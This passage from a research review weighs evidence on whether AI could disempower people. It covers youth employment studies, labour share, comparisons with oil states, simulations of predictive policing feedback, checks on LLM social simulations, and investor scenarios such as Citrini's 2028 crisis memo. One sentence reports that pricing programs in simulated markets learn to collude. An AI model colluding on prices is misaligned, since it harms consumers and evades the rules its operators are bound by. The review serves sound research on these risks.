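| Remote work makes it harder to train beginners | Adjusted for how many job adverts offer remote work | 15 points |
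| Graduates faced other problems, such as disrupted schooling | Adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation | 9 points |

When they adjusted for interest rates, remote work and education together, the gap was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This result is hard to interpret. AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Or graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons.

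Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and then fell back. By November 2022 they were about where they had been in 2018 and 2019, relative to the least exposed. The decline continued for more than three years after that, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

How people use AI is evidence that it is at least partly responsible. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly had Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they mainly used it for help. Interest rates would not obviously produce that difference.

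The study is weaker on external validity. ADP's clients in the study were larger than typical American firms and had more exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 points in a national survey, which was within the margin of error. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early, descriptive indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

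### What Danish records add

The payroll study shows which occupations AI could affect, but not which firms use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) fills this gap for Denmark. It links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay, hours and jobs. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists and office clerks.

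The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which took the change in pay for people who adopted chatbots and subtracted the change for similar people who did not. If pay rose by 5% in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero, even if adopters had always earned more. The method assumes that without chatbots, pay would have changed at the same rate in both groups.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on average pay or hours by December 2024, and their estimates rule out one larger than 2%. Tasks had changed more. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI where employers did not promote it, and about 17% where employers did. Most users who saved time spent it on other work. Sceptics of the disempowerment chain would expect these results at this stage.

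Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers' jobs more than other firms. This is evidence against the idea that companies adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners, but it does not rule out AI as a cause. A firm may stop hiring because it expects to use AI later, or because it is losing customers to a competitor that already uses it. In either case, comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss some of the effect.

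The records also end in 2024, before most companies could give long tasks to AI agents. The American gap was still widening in June 2026, so both studies could be right about their own periods. Repeating the Danish study with 2026 data could show whether the null result still holds.

### Call centres and the labour share

Call centres should be an early test, since much of the work consists of conversations that language models can handle. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official figures showing that the number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by about 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in 2026. Between 30% and 45% of American call-centre workers leave each year, so companies could have cut far more jobs by not replacing workers who left.

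Some of those jobs may have moved abroad. Rogelberg reported in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-centre employment was still growing. AI may have helped by lowering language barriers. Fortune (2026) describes earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. American job counts alone therefore cannot show whether AI replaced people or made it easier to hire them elsewhere. If call-centre employment fell worldwide while customer enquiries held steady, replacement would be the better explanation.

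Even that would not be a strong test of Restrepo's model. He lists customer support as possible supplementary work, but says only that firms may leave some of this work to people, so the model is consistent with call centres keeping their human staff or losing them all.

The US labour share for businesses outside farming was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Much of the fall came between 2000 and the mid-2010s, long before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed offshoring, weaker unions, the growing power of large firms and older forms of automation. The level depends on how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between pay and profit, which is one reason the Bureau's figure differs from the figure of about 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use.

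A further fall in the national labour share would therefore be weak evidence about AI. A better test would compare industries that use AI heavily with similar ones that do not, and check whether their labour shares were already moving apart before 2022.

### Results that would separate the models

The data so far do little to favour one model over another. Restrepo's model leaves out young people looking for a first job and assumes that wages always adjust until employers want to hire everyone available. In the American payroll records, hiring changed while basic pay hardly did, which his model was not designed to explain. Imas and colleagues say the decline in entry-level jobs fits their model because beginners' abilities are the closest to what AI can do, but many simpler accounts of automation would also predict that decline.

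Anecdotes have the same problem. Lichtenberg suggests that construction workers who earn about 32% more on data-centre projects resemble the workers in Restrepo's model whose tasks AI cannot do yet. But a building boom would raise their pay whether or not the model was right, so the higher pay is almost no evidence for the model.

Other results would be more informative:

| Result | What it would support |
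|---|---|
| Pay for a job tracks the cost of the computing power that could do it, while the economy grows much faster | Restrepo's model |
| Labour share stops falling in industries where AI does most tasks, and pay there rises with output | A model in which some essential work still needs people |
| Doubling the number of AI agents on a project more than doubles what they produce | The giant AI firms in *Organizing Intelligence* |
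| Most job losses happen when firms with few employees drive others out of business | Sudden displacement between firms |

Imas and colleagues cite estimates which imply that doubling the number of AI agents raises output by only about 40% to 60%. By that measure, AI is well below the threshold for giant firms, although the estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. Imas and colleagues recommend repeating these measurements for each new generation of models. They would also track what firms spend on AI compared with wages, and follow individual workers as they move between employers. These data would show whether AI is changing jobs inside firms or replacing the firms.

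### From lost income to lost influence

Even if labour's share of income fell to 1%, that would not prove that people had lost political influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires that a government stops responding to its citizens once it no longer depends on their work.

The first half of this step is about tax. Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of the economy:

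s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour share and ε describes how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, for illustration, a government can raise at most 33% of national income by taxing work when labour share is 50%, and about 1% when labour share is 1%. A state could not survive on 1%, so it would have to tax consumption, profits or AI itself.

The second half of the argument is that such a state would neglect its people. The main support is a comparison with states that depend on oil income. Irwin and colleagues say that oil money removed the incentive to look after citizens in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and that most people there live in abject poverty. They do not test the claim, and the description does not fit Saudi Arabia or Oman, which are fairly rich. Those two countries better illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably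 but have little say.

The best-known evidence comes from Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after adjusting for income and other differences. It also found at least tentative support for three mechanisms. Oil governments could keep taxes low and spend generously, so people had less reason to demand representation. They could also pay for stronger security forces. And oil wealth did not move people into the industrial and service jobs that often go with demands for democracy.

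Comparisons between countries can mislead, because oil states may differ from others for reasons that predate oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when companies found oil there in 1938. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to remove this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled data going back to 1800 and tested whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, comparing each country with its own past and with similar countries that lacked these resources. They found no such effect over the long run, and in some of their tests resources seemed to help democracy.

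Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo's long-run data combined two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most oil production in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data to account for this change, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980.

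David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark studied dictatorships and democracies separately in *The Political Resource Curse* (2014). Using data from 1816 to 2006, they found that greater dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, fits this pattern.

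Based on these studies, oil money probably helps existing autocrats stay in power when they control it themselves. The studies provide much weaker evidence that new revenue makes a democracy undemocratic.

### How far an AI-funded state would resemble an oil state

The companies that build the most advanced AI are mostly in the United States and China. The evidence from oil suggests AI revenue could help an undemocratic government resist pressure for change. For the United States, the record of oil-rich democracies is more reassuring, although all of them still needed their citizens for nearly everything except oil revenue.

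An AI-funded state might not need human workers, as oil states still do. Saudi Arabia needs police officers, soldiers, teachers and clerks, even if it pays them with oil money. Many of its other workers are foreigners who cannot vote, but they can leave or refuse to work. If AI could do all these jobs, a government would depend on people for neither taxes nor labour, and the oil comparison would understate the danger. No oil state has been in that position, so researchers cannot use studies of oil states to measure how much worse it would be.

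Governments may also have less control over AI revenue than over oil revenue. Oil stays in the ground until someone extracts it, so governments could nationalise it relatively easily. Irwin and colleagues point out that AI companies can move profits and intellectual property to low-tax countries. If governments fail to tax these companies, the closest parallel may be oil states before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the profit. Citizens could then lose influence to companies, which studies of state revenue and democracy would largely miss.

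People would also remain customers for longer than they remained workers. A government that taxed consumption would still depend on their spending, but if most of their money came from the state, the government would be taxing its own payments. Any leverage people had as customers would also depend on who else was buying. In Restrepo's model, the owners of computing power receive almost all income, so their spending could support the economy without anyone else's.

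Researchers can improve on the oil comparison before AGI exists by studying Ireland, a democracy that gets much of its tax revenue from a small number of foreign technology and drug companies. In some ways, this makes it closer to an AI-funded state than Saudi Arabia is. A researcher could compare how closely Irish policy followed public opinion before and after this revenue grew, using similar countries to estimate what would have happened without the growth. If policy followed opinion just as closely afterward, that would be evidence against the idea that such revenue alone makes a democracy unresponsive. It would be much weaker evidence about a state that no longer needed its workers.

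## Running and checking simulations

Restrepo could solve his model on paper, but many systems have too many interacting actors for that. In an agent-based simulation, a researcher gives each simulated actor, such as a police officer or voter, rules to follow, then runs the program to see what pattern the actors produce together. Chance usually affects the result, so she runs the simulation many times. The method suits the study of system-level harm because such harm can occur even when every actor follows a reasonable rule.

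### Two districts with equal crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Suppose a town has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. The police used to patrol North more, so their files list 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. Each week they send out 20 patrols. Every patrol finds one crime wherever it goes, and the police record only the crimes that patrols find.

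If the police divide the patrols in proportion to the records, 12 go to North and 8 to South in the first week. If they send every patrol to the district with more records, all 20 go to North.

| Week | Proportional patrols: crimes on file (North / South) | North's share | All patrols to the top district: crimes on file (North / South) | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 40 | 60% | 60 / 40 | 60% |
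| 1 | 72 / 48 | 60% | 80 / 40 | 67% |
| 2 | 84 / 56 | 60% | 100 / 40 | 71% |
| 3 | 96 / 64 | 60% | 120 / 40 | 75% |
| 10 | 180 / 120 | 60% | 260 / 40 | 87% |

Neither rule corrects the original error. Proportional patrols preserve it, but the gap between the districts grows from 20 recorded crimes to 60. A town council could easily mistake this for a crime wave in North. Under the other rule, South appears to have no new crime.

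The software is good at predicting where the police will record crime, so an auditor who compared its predictions with police records would pass it, just as an audit against cost would have passed the hospital algorithm. With proportional patrols, the police could find the error by dividing recorded crimes by patrols, which gives one crime per patrol in both districts. If no patrol ever visits South, they can't calculate a rate for it.

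### What the policing simulations found

Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this loop for Oakland, California, using the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program. Lum summarised the work in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a post for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Science News reported in *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* that the pair ran the algorithm on drug crimes from 2010. Police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than outside those areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). Lum and Isaac also used public health data to estimate where drug users lived, and found them spread much more evenly across the city. The algorithm nevertheless kept sending police back to the same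 neighbourhoods.

People do not always commit drug crimes near home, so the estimated map could be wrong. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends the map by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. It also points out that the feedback does not depend on the map. If police find extra crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and add it to the records, the algorithm will send them there more often. The map matters only for the separate claim that Oakland's police were already looking in the wrong places.

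In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled the loop mathematically as an urn of red and black balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime in the red or the black district. Each day an officer draws a ball, returns it and patrols the district of that colour. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

Even when the two districts have equal crime, the long-run division of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every division is equally likely, so one of two identical districts could end up with 90% of the patrols. If it starts with 60 balls for the first district and 40 for the second, the first district will end up with about 50% to 70% of the patrols in 95% of cases.

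If crime rates differ even slightly between two districts, the model eventually sends every patrol to one of them. In Ensign and colleagues' example, an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other. On the model's average path, starting with 50 recorded crimes in each district, the second district's share reaches 90% only after more than a trillion recorded crimes. A police force that always chose the top district would reach that share within weeks. The rule for assigning patrols therefore matters far more in practice than the theorem suggests, and Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol as sending officers to the areas with the highest predicted crime.

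Residents' reports weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for how much the reports weaken it. In their example, the 10% district has 48% of the crime. It gets 46% of the patrols if residents' reports have half the weight in the data, but only 38% if they have a tenth of the weight. The researchers also found a way to adjust the data so that the software learns the true crime rates.

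### The Los Angeles field test

Police in three divisions of Los Angeles tested predictive policing between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported its effect on crime, and *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests in the same experiment.

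Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days, and a police analyst chose them on the others. The officers did not know about the difference. The comparison covered 510 days across the three divisions.

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% on the analysts' days.

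This is useful evidence about that program, but it tests only part of the claims based on the simulations. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report. Lum and Isaac's simulated loop used drug crimes, which police record mainly when they go looking for them. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this and say pessimism may be warranted if a program learns from arrests or from crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

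The experiment compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have had biases of their own. If both maps sent officers to the same neighbourhoods because of the same biases, the experiment would have found no difference. It also could not have detected a feedback loop that builds up over months, because the police switched between maps from day to day, and anything officers recorded on one of the algorithm's days could influence the analyst's map the next week. To detect such a loop, researchers would have to assign each district to a single method and keep the districts' records separate.

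The researchers had data on arrests but not on stops or searches, and two of them, Brantingham and Mohler, had co-founded PredPol. Both believers in the drug-crime loop and doubters could have predicted the Los Angeles result, so it barely favors either view (the likelihood ratio is close to one).

### When language models play the people

In the policing simulations, researchers wrote every rule themselves. In an LLM social simulation, a large language model generates each actor's actions from the researcher's written description of the person and the situation. The researcher doesn't have to invent a rule for how an official reacts to an angry letter, but she also has no rule to inspect.

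In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much simulation results depend on details that researchers tend to treat as unimportant. Their first test was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers ran 30 games of ten rounds each for every condition.

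Both players received the same instructions, to be strategic and maximise their own points, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When GPT-5.2 played both sides, it cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The largest gap between formats was about 77 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the format they happened to use, researchers could have reported that AI agents learn to cooperate, or the opposite.

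The program could exaggerate such gaps because it counted a defection whenever a model twice gave an answer that the program could not read. A format that confused the model could therefore make it look selfish. The researchers logged these cases, so their effect on the results can be checked.

Their second test simulated an echo chamber, a network in which people mostly hear from those who agree with them. The simulation had 100 agents with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Over 15 rounds, the agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent, and they saw only their neighbours' posts. When the starting network had few links between like-minded agents, 46% of reposts and replies were between agents on the same side. With slightly more such links, the share was 54%. It was 76% when supporters of regulation held the best-connected positions, compared with 69%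 when opponents held them.

Ye and colleagues do not count this as a flaw, since real networks also differ in who knows whom. Researchers making a claim about echo chambers should specify which kind of network it applies to. The layout of a persona, however, has no counterpart in society, so a result that depends on it applies only to the program.

The May study found that agents formed stronger echo chambers when they saw ten posts at a time instead of five, while making them active more often had no significant effect. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study the same team published in October, found that for GPT-5.2 the number of posts no longer mattered, but how often agents were active did. DeepSeek's gap in the Prisoner's Dilemma grew from about 1 point to almost 8, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 75. The May study had not adjusted its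 significance tests for the number of comparisons, so some of its smaller effects may have been due to chance. The largest effect held up, but the other changes show that a single robustness check can give unreliable results.

### Matching the checks to the claim

Ye and colleagues distinguish three levels of claim and want stronger checks for each. The examples below apply their levels to a simulated ministry that uses AI advisers.

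| Level | Example of a claim | What the researcher should check |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Officials might stop questioning AI advice | Whether the result survives a change of prompt, model and random seed, the number that sets the chance events in a run |
| Mechanism | They stop because they have too little time to check it | The same, plus changes to the officials' personas and memory, who talks to whom, the ministry's rules and how she measures the outcome |
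| Policy | Giving them more time would keep them questioning it | The most thorough version of all these checks, because readers may take the result as a forecast |

Nobody can test every combination of choices. Ye and colleagues suggest starting with those most likely to affect the claim, trying more than two versions of each, and using several companies' models before saying anything about "LLM agents" in general. They recommend that researchers decide before running the simulation how much change would count as failure, and list what they left untested.

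Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, are stricter. They accept language models in exploratory work if the pattern survives similar checks. For claims about causes, they would allow a language model only as a limited part of a conventional simulation whose other rules researchers can inspect, and only if it explains more than a simple rule would. They don't consider exact predictions, such as election results, supported yet. They also warn of "physics washing", in which a carefully built simulated city makes its residents seem credible even though nobody has checked their behaviour.

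### Comparing simulated people with real ones

A simulation's result can stay the same whichever prompt or model is used and still be wrong about people. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg call validation the central challenge for these simulations. In Ye and colleagues' summary of their argument, language models may make simulated people more realistic but also add new sources of uncertainty. Researchers can't see how a model reaches a decision. Its training gives it cultural biases and may make it unusually agreeable, and its answers vary randomly and with the wording of the prompt. Larooij and Törnberg's review found that most studies relied on whether the behaviour seemed believable, and nearly all reported a single run.

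Believable behaviour is a poor test of a simulation because language models are trained to produce plausible text. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that a model can sound like a voter or a patient but make decisions in a completely different way. They add that conversations between agents leave out much of what shapes behaviour, such as laws, prices and the ranking of posts.

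Simulated people also tend to be too alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that fewer than half had checked whether the agents varied as much as people do. Most of those that checked found less variation. In one number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured the same popular answers as people (33, 50 and 66) but gave far fewer unusual ones.

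When a few unusual people can change the outcome, a simulation has to reproduce how people differ as well as their average. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model of crowds, which also works for officials who receive an improper order. Suppose there are 100 officials. One refuses without waiting for anyone, another refuses once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to 99. Each refusal triggers the next until all 100 have refused. If every official instead waits for 50 colleagues, the average number they wait for is almost the same, but nobody refuses. Simulating 100 average officials could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the safeguard that Kulveit and colleagues see in officials' power to refuse.

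Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a technology forum on Voat, a website similar to Reddit, and compared 30 simulated months with 30 real ones. Their paper, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, is one of the more careful comparisons with real data. They used a model without the usual safety training because ordinary chatbots are too polite to imitate an argumentative forum.

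| Measure | Simulation | Real forum |
|---|---|---|
| Users per month | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Share of threads started by the most active 1% of users | 5% | 30% |
| Average toxicity score of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The simulation matched the real Voat forum in numbers of users and threads, within the margin of error. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had used other months of Voat data to set the simulated forum's growth and activity. Almost every simulated topic also had a real counterpart, but the researchers had given the agents technology interests and links from the real forum.

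The mismatches are more informative about the agents. Real forums depend on a few extremely active people, and the simulation had far too few of them. Its average toxicity was moderately too high, at 0.14 compared with 0.12 in the real data, but this average combined two opposite errors. Opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones, while comments were about 15% less toxic. The agents had no memory of their own, which may help explain why they returned to the same people less often than real users did.

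Tomašević and colleagues say researchers would have to repeat the comparison with real data for any other community. No such data exist yet for a ministry in 2035. A researcher who simulates one can check whether her simulated officials behave like today's officials, but not whether they behave like officials who have worked with AI for ten years.

### Studying AI agents themselves

Some of these problems are less serious when the question is about AI agents rather than people. Researchers who want to know how AI agents would bargain, share information or set prices can put AI agents in the simulation. The simulated actors are then close to the ones under study, and researchers don't have to assume that they behave like humans. In some simulated markets, for example, pricing programs learn to collude.

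Findings that would undermine a simulation of people can count as results when the simulation is of AI agents. If copies of a model all act alike in a simulation, the copies that companies use may also act alike. If a change of layout turns a cooperative agent into a selfish one, a company could make that change by accident. Ye and colleagues found that formatting GPT-5.2's persona as a list instead of a paragraph changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, but by 75 points when it played against itself. Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek. Testing each agent alone would have missed most of the effect in GPT-5.2, which is direct evidence of how a system-level problem can arise.

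External validity is still a problem, because agents in a ten-round game have no customers, legal duties or colleagues who might intervene, and companies replace their models often. Observing agents outside the laboratory avoids some of these problems. Li and Tao mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where tens of thousands of agents reportedly developed forms of government and even a religion. But agents trained on many texts about religion may produce one even if it serves no purpose, so such reports are weak evidence of how agents would behave in a bank.

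The two kinds of study are also easy to mix. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) had language models play AI companies, funders and a regulator. People still run most such organisations, so the models stood in for people. If companies let AI set their strategy, the same simulation would be closer to a study of the real actors.

### What a simulation should report

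Dave and colleagues' study is nevertheless a good example of how to report results. The researchers examined what happens when organisations that test AI systems keep their questions secret so that companies can't train for them. Secrecy brought test scores closer to users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests, but moved them further apart on the other three.

The researchers rated each assumption as calibrated to data, anchored in outside evidence or stipulated. They also ran a version in which the secret tests rewarded the same abilities as the public ones. The three gaps had widened in all ten of the original runs with language models, but in this version each test's gap widened in only 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. When simple rules replaced the language models, the direction of the change was the same on 12 of the 13 tests. Starting with a different set of tests changed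 which gaps widened. Dave and colleagues therefore call the simulation a source of hypotheses and say it does not predict any real market.

Before a simulation counts as evidence of a future harm, its report should include at least:

- the claim and its level, written down before the final runs
- the source of every important assumption, including those the researchers made up
- the number of runs, how much they varied and how many showed no harm
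- the result with the supposed cause switched off
- the result with other wording, other models and simple rules in place of language models
- the real data it matched and failed to match, and which of those data the researchers had used to build it
- an observation in the real world that would count against it

Suppose human officials in a simulated ministry reject 20% of an AI system's recommendations at first and 2% after five simulated years. The researcher says they have come to trust the system because it is usually right. To test this, she should run the simulation again with a system that is often wrong. If rejections still fall to 2%, the system's accuracy cannot explain the drop. The model playing the officials may simply grow more agreeable as the conversation gets longer.

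If rejections stay at 20% in the second version, her explanation has passed one test. But if she adjusted the personas until rejections fell, she would probably have got the first result even if real officials would keep checking, so the likelihood ratio would be close to one. If she instead chose the settings beforehand from real offices' records, and rejections fell across several models, the ratio would be higher. She could then predict how quickly rejections should fall in a ministry that has just adopted such a system, and compare the prediction with the ministry's records a year later.

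## Writing and judging narrative scenarios

A narrative scenario describes one possible future as a sequence of causes and effects. Its writer only has to explain how each event leads to the next, whereas a researcher simulating a ministry has to specify every official, either by hand or through a language model. Scenarios therefore take little work, and they can cover markets, elections and public opinion in a few pages. They are also easy to get wrong, because the method does little to stop a writer from choosing whatever events produce the ending she has in mind.

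### What a scenario is for

Armed forces, governments and companies have planned with scenarios since the 1950s, and computer scientists have recently taken up the method. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 papers from the past decade that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies, 21 of them mainly about AI. They cite a distinction between scenarios about what will happen, what can happen and how to reach a chosen goal. Most scenarios of system-level harm are about what can happen, but readers easily mistake them for forecasts.

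A scenario can show that a path is conceivable. Someone who thinks citizens can lose control of a state only through a coup or an invasion has to reconsider after reading a coherent account in which they lose it while elections continue and nobody seizes power. One such account is enough, but it provides little evidence of how likely that future is.

Writing out the path also exposes hidden steps. A writer who turns "AI will take people's jobs and the economy will collapse" into a story has to decide who loses work first, what those people live on, why the firms that save on wages do not spend the money elsewhere, and what the government does in the meantime. Economists and fieldworkers can then check each answer.

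Planners also use scenarios to prepare responses. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend treating AI forecasts as defence planners treat a conflict over Taiwan. Those planners may disagree about how likely the conflict is, but they prepare for it because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. A finance ministry could do the same with a scenario in which income tax receipts collapse, and work out now what it would tax instead. A probability alone is less useful for this, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether a particular policy would make it less likely. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to say how their estimates would change under different policies.

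### Experts and affected people as authors

Experts write most of the scenarios that policymakers read. They know the technology and can keep a complicated story consistent, but Barnett and colleagues cite research showing that expert assessments of new technologies are prone to bias. Authors also choose whose experience to describe. Investors imagining an AI crisis will probably write about share prices and loans, while parents who had dealt with the Dutch tax office might start with a stopped payment and a letter that nobody would explain.

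In participatory scenario writing, the people a technology affects write the stories or help plan them. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger asked 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers to write stories about generative AI in the news. They analysed the stories for the harms the participants expected and the remedies they wanted, and compared the groups.

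The degree of participation varies. A tax office that collects parents' stories and decides by itself what to do with them has only consulted the parents. If the parents choose the subject and control how the office uses the results, they own the process.

Participants know things that experts miss, such as which form people always fill in wrongly or what happens when they complain. They may know much less about what AI will be able to do, and may repeat what they have read in the news. If 60 out of 100 participants write about losing their jobs, this shows how many have the worry in mind, not how likely job loss is. Experts could specify what an AI system can do, and caseworkers and claimants could write separately about what would happen in their office if it arrived.

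### A memo from June 2028

The most widely discussed AI scenario of early 2026 was *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which the investment research firm Citrini Research wrote with Alap Shah. It appeared on 22 February as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Citrini called it a scenario rather than a prediction. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, had been warning of a white-collar recession since at least April 2025, according to *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

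The story starts when AI coding tools become good enough for companies to build rough copies of software they used to rent, so their suppliers have to cut prices. The suppliers respond by laying off staff and spending some of the savings on AI. Many of them charge per user, so they lose money again when their customers lay off staff too.

Consumers then let AI agents shop for them. The agents compare every price and never stay with a delivery app out of habit, which ruins companies that profit from people's impatience. The agents also avoid credit card fees by paying in digital currencies.

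Citrini's scenario describes "a feedback loop with no natural brake". Office workers who lose their jobs spend less or take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now earns $45,000 driving for Uber, and thousands of people like her push down pay for existing drivers. Companies that sell to these workers lose revenue, buy more AI to protect their profits, and lay off more people.

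In 2027 the trouble reaches the financial system. Software companies default on their loans, many of which life insurers hold, so household savings are at risk. Lenders start to doubt mortgages that were sound when they made them. By 2028 the government is collecting 12% less revenue than its forecasters expected, just as more people need help, and the labour share has fallen to 46%, from 56% in 2024.

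The memo is better than many scenarios in that it contains dates and numbers readers can check and explains why the usual recovery from a recession might not come. But Citrini also mixed invented news headlines with real events, describing the fictional default in September 2027 in the same matter-of-fact style as the real $10.2 billion purchase of the software company Zendesk in 2022.

### Citadel's reply

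The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days with *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), which cited an unemployment rate of 4.28%, an 11% rise in job adverts for software engineers over the previous year, and survey data in which daily use of AI at work was fairly stable.

The unemployment rate was weak evidence. Citrini had written that the feedback loops had not yet begun, so low unemployment in February 2026 was about equally likely whether or not a crisis was coming. The job adverts were more informative, because Citrini's scenario starts with software.

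Citadel also proposed a limit on automation that Citrini had left out. If companies automate quickly, their demand for computing power makes it more expensive, and at some point people are cheaper again. How soon this happens depends on the initial price gap. In the memo, an AI agent does the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. The agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before she was cheaper to employ. But Citrini made up that price, and a real agent might need far more computing power and human supervision.

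Citadel's strongest objection is to Citrini's idea of "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the rest of the economy. In those accounts, every unit of output also counts as somebody's spending. If output rises while consumers buy less, investment, government spending or net exports must make up the difference. Citrini therefore needs to explain what happens to the money companies save on wages.

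Krugman makes a similar argument in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. If AI makes some products cheaper, the people who buy them have money left for other things. He can think of no case in which technological disruption of an industry caused a wider economic crisis. He allows one exception, in which the losers have borrowed so heavily that they cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs, but he sees no evidence that this is happening. Citrini had tried to describe such losers, in indebted software companies and households with large mortgages, but did not show that their debts were large enough to have this effect.

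### Imas's model of collapsing demand

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by Alex Imas, works out what it would take for automation to shrink the economy. It starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, who each want 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Machines take over all the work, so the workers have nothing to spend. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200.

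In the formal version, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. People also buy a basic amount whatever their income. If firms produce only what people buy, output is

Y = B / (1 − m)

where B is the basic amount and m is the average share of an extra dollar that people spend. With a labour share of 60%, m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. If B is 38, output is 38 / 0.38 = 100.

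AI then cuts labour's share of income to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. People already have most of what they want, so B rises only to 40. Since owners now receive nearly all income, m falls to 0.235, and output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52. The economy has shrunk by nearly 48%, although it could produce much more than before.

Citrini's labour shares give a smaller fall. If output starts at 100 and the labour share drops from 56% to 46%, output falls to about 85. A 17% rise in B would prevent this. The result therefore depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall.

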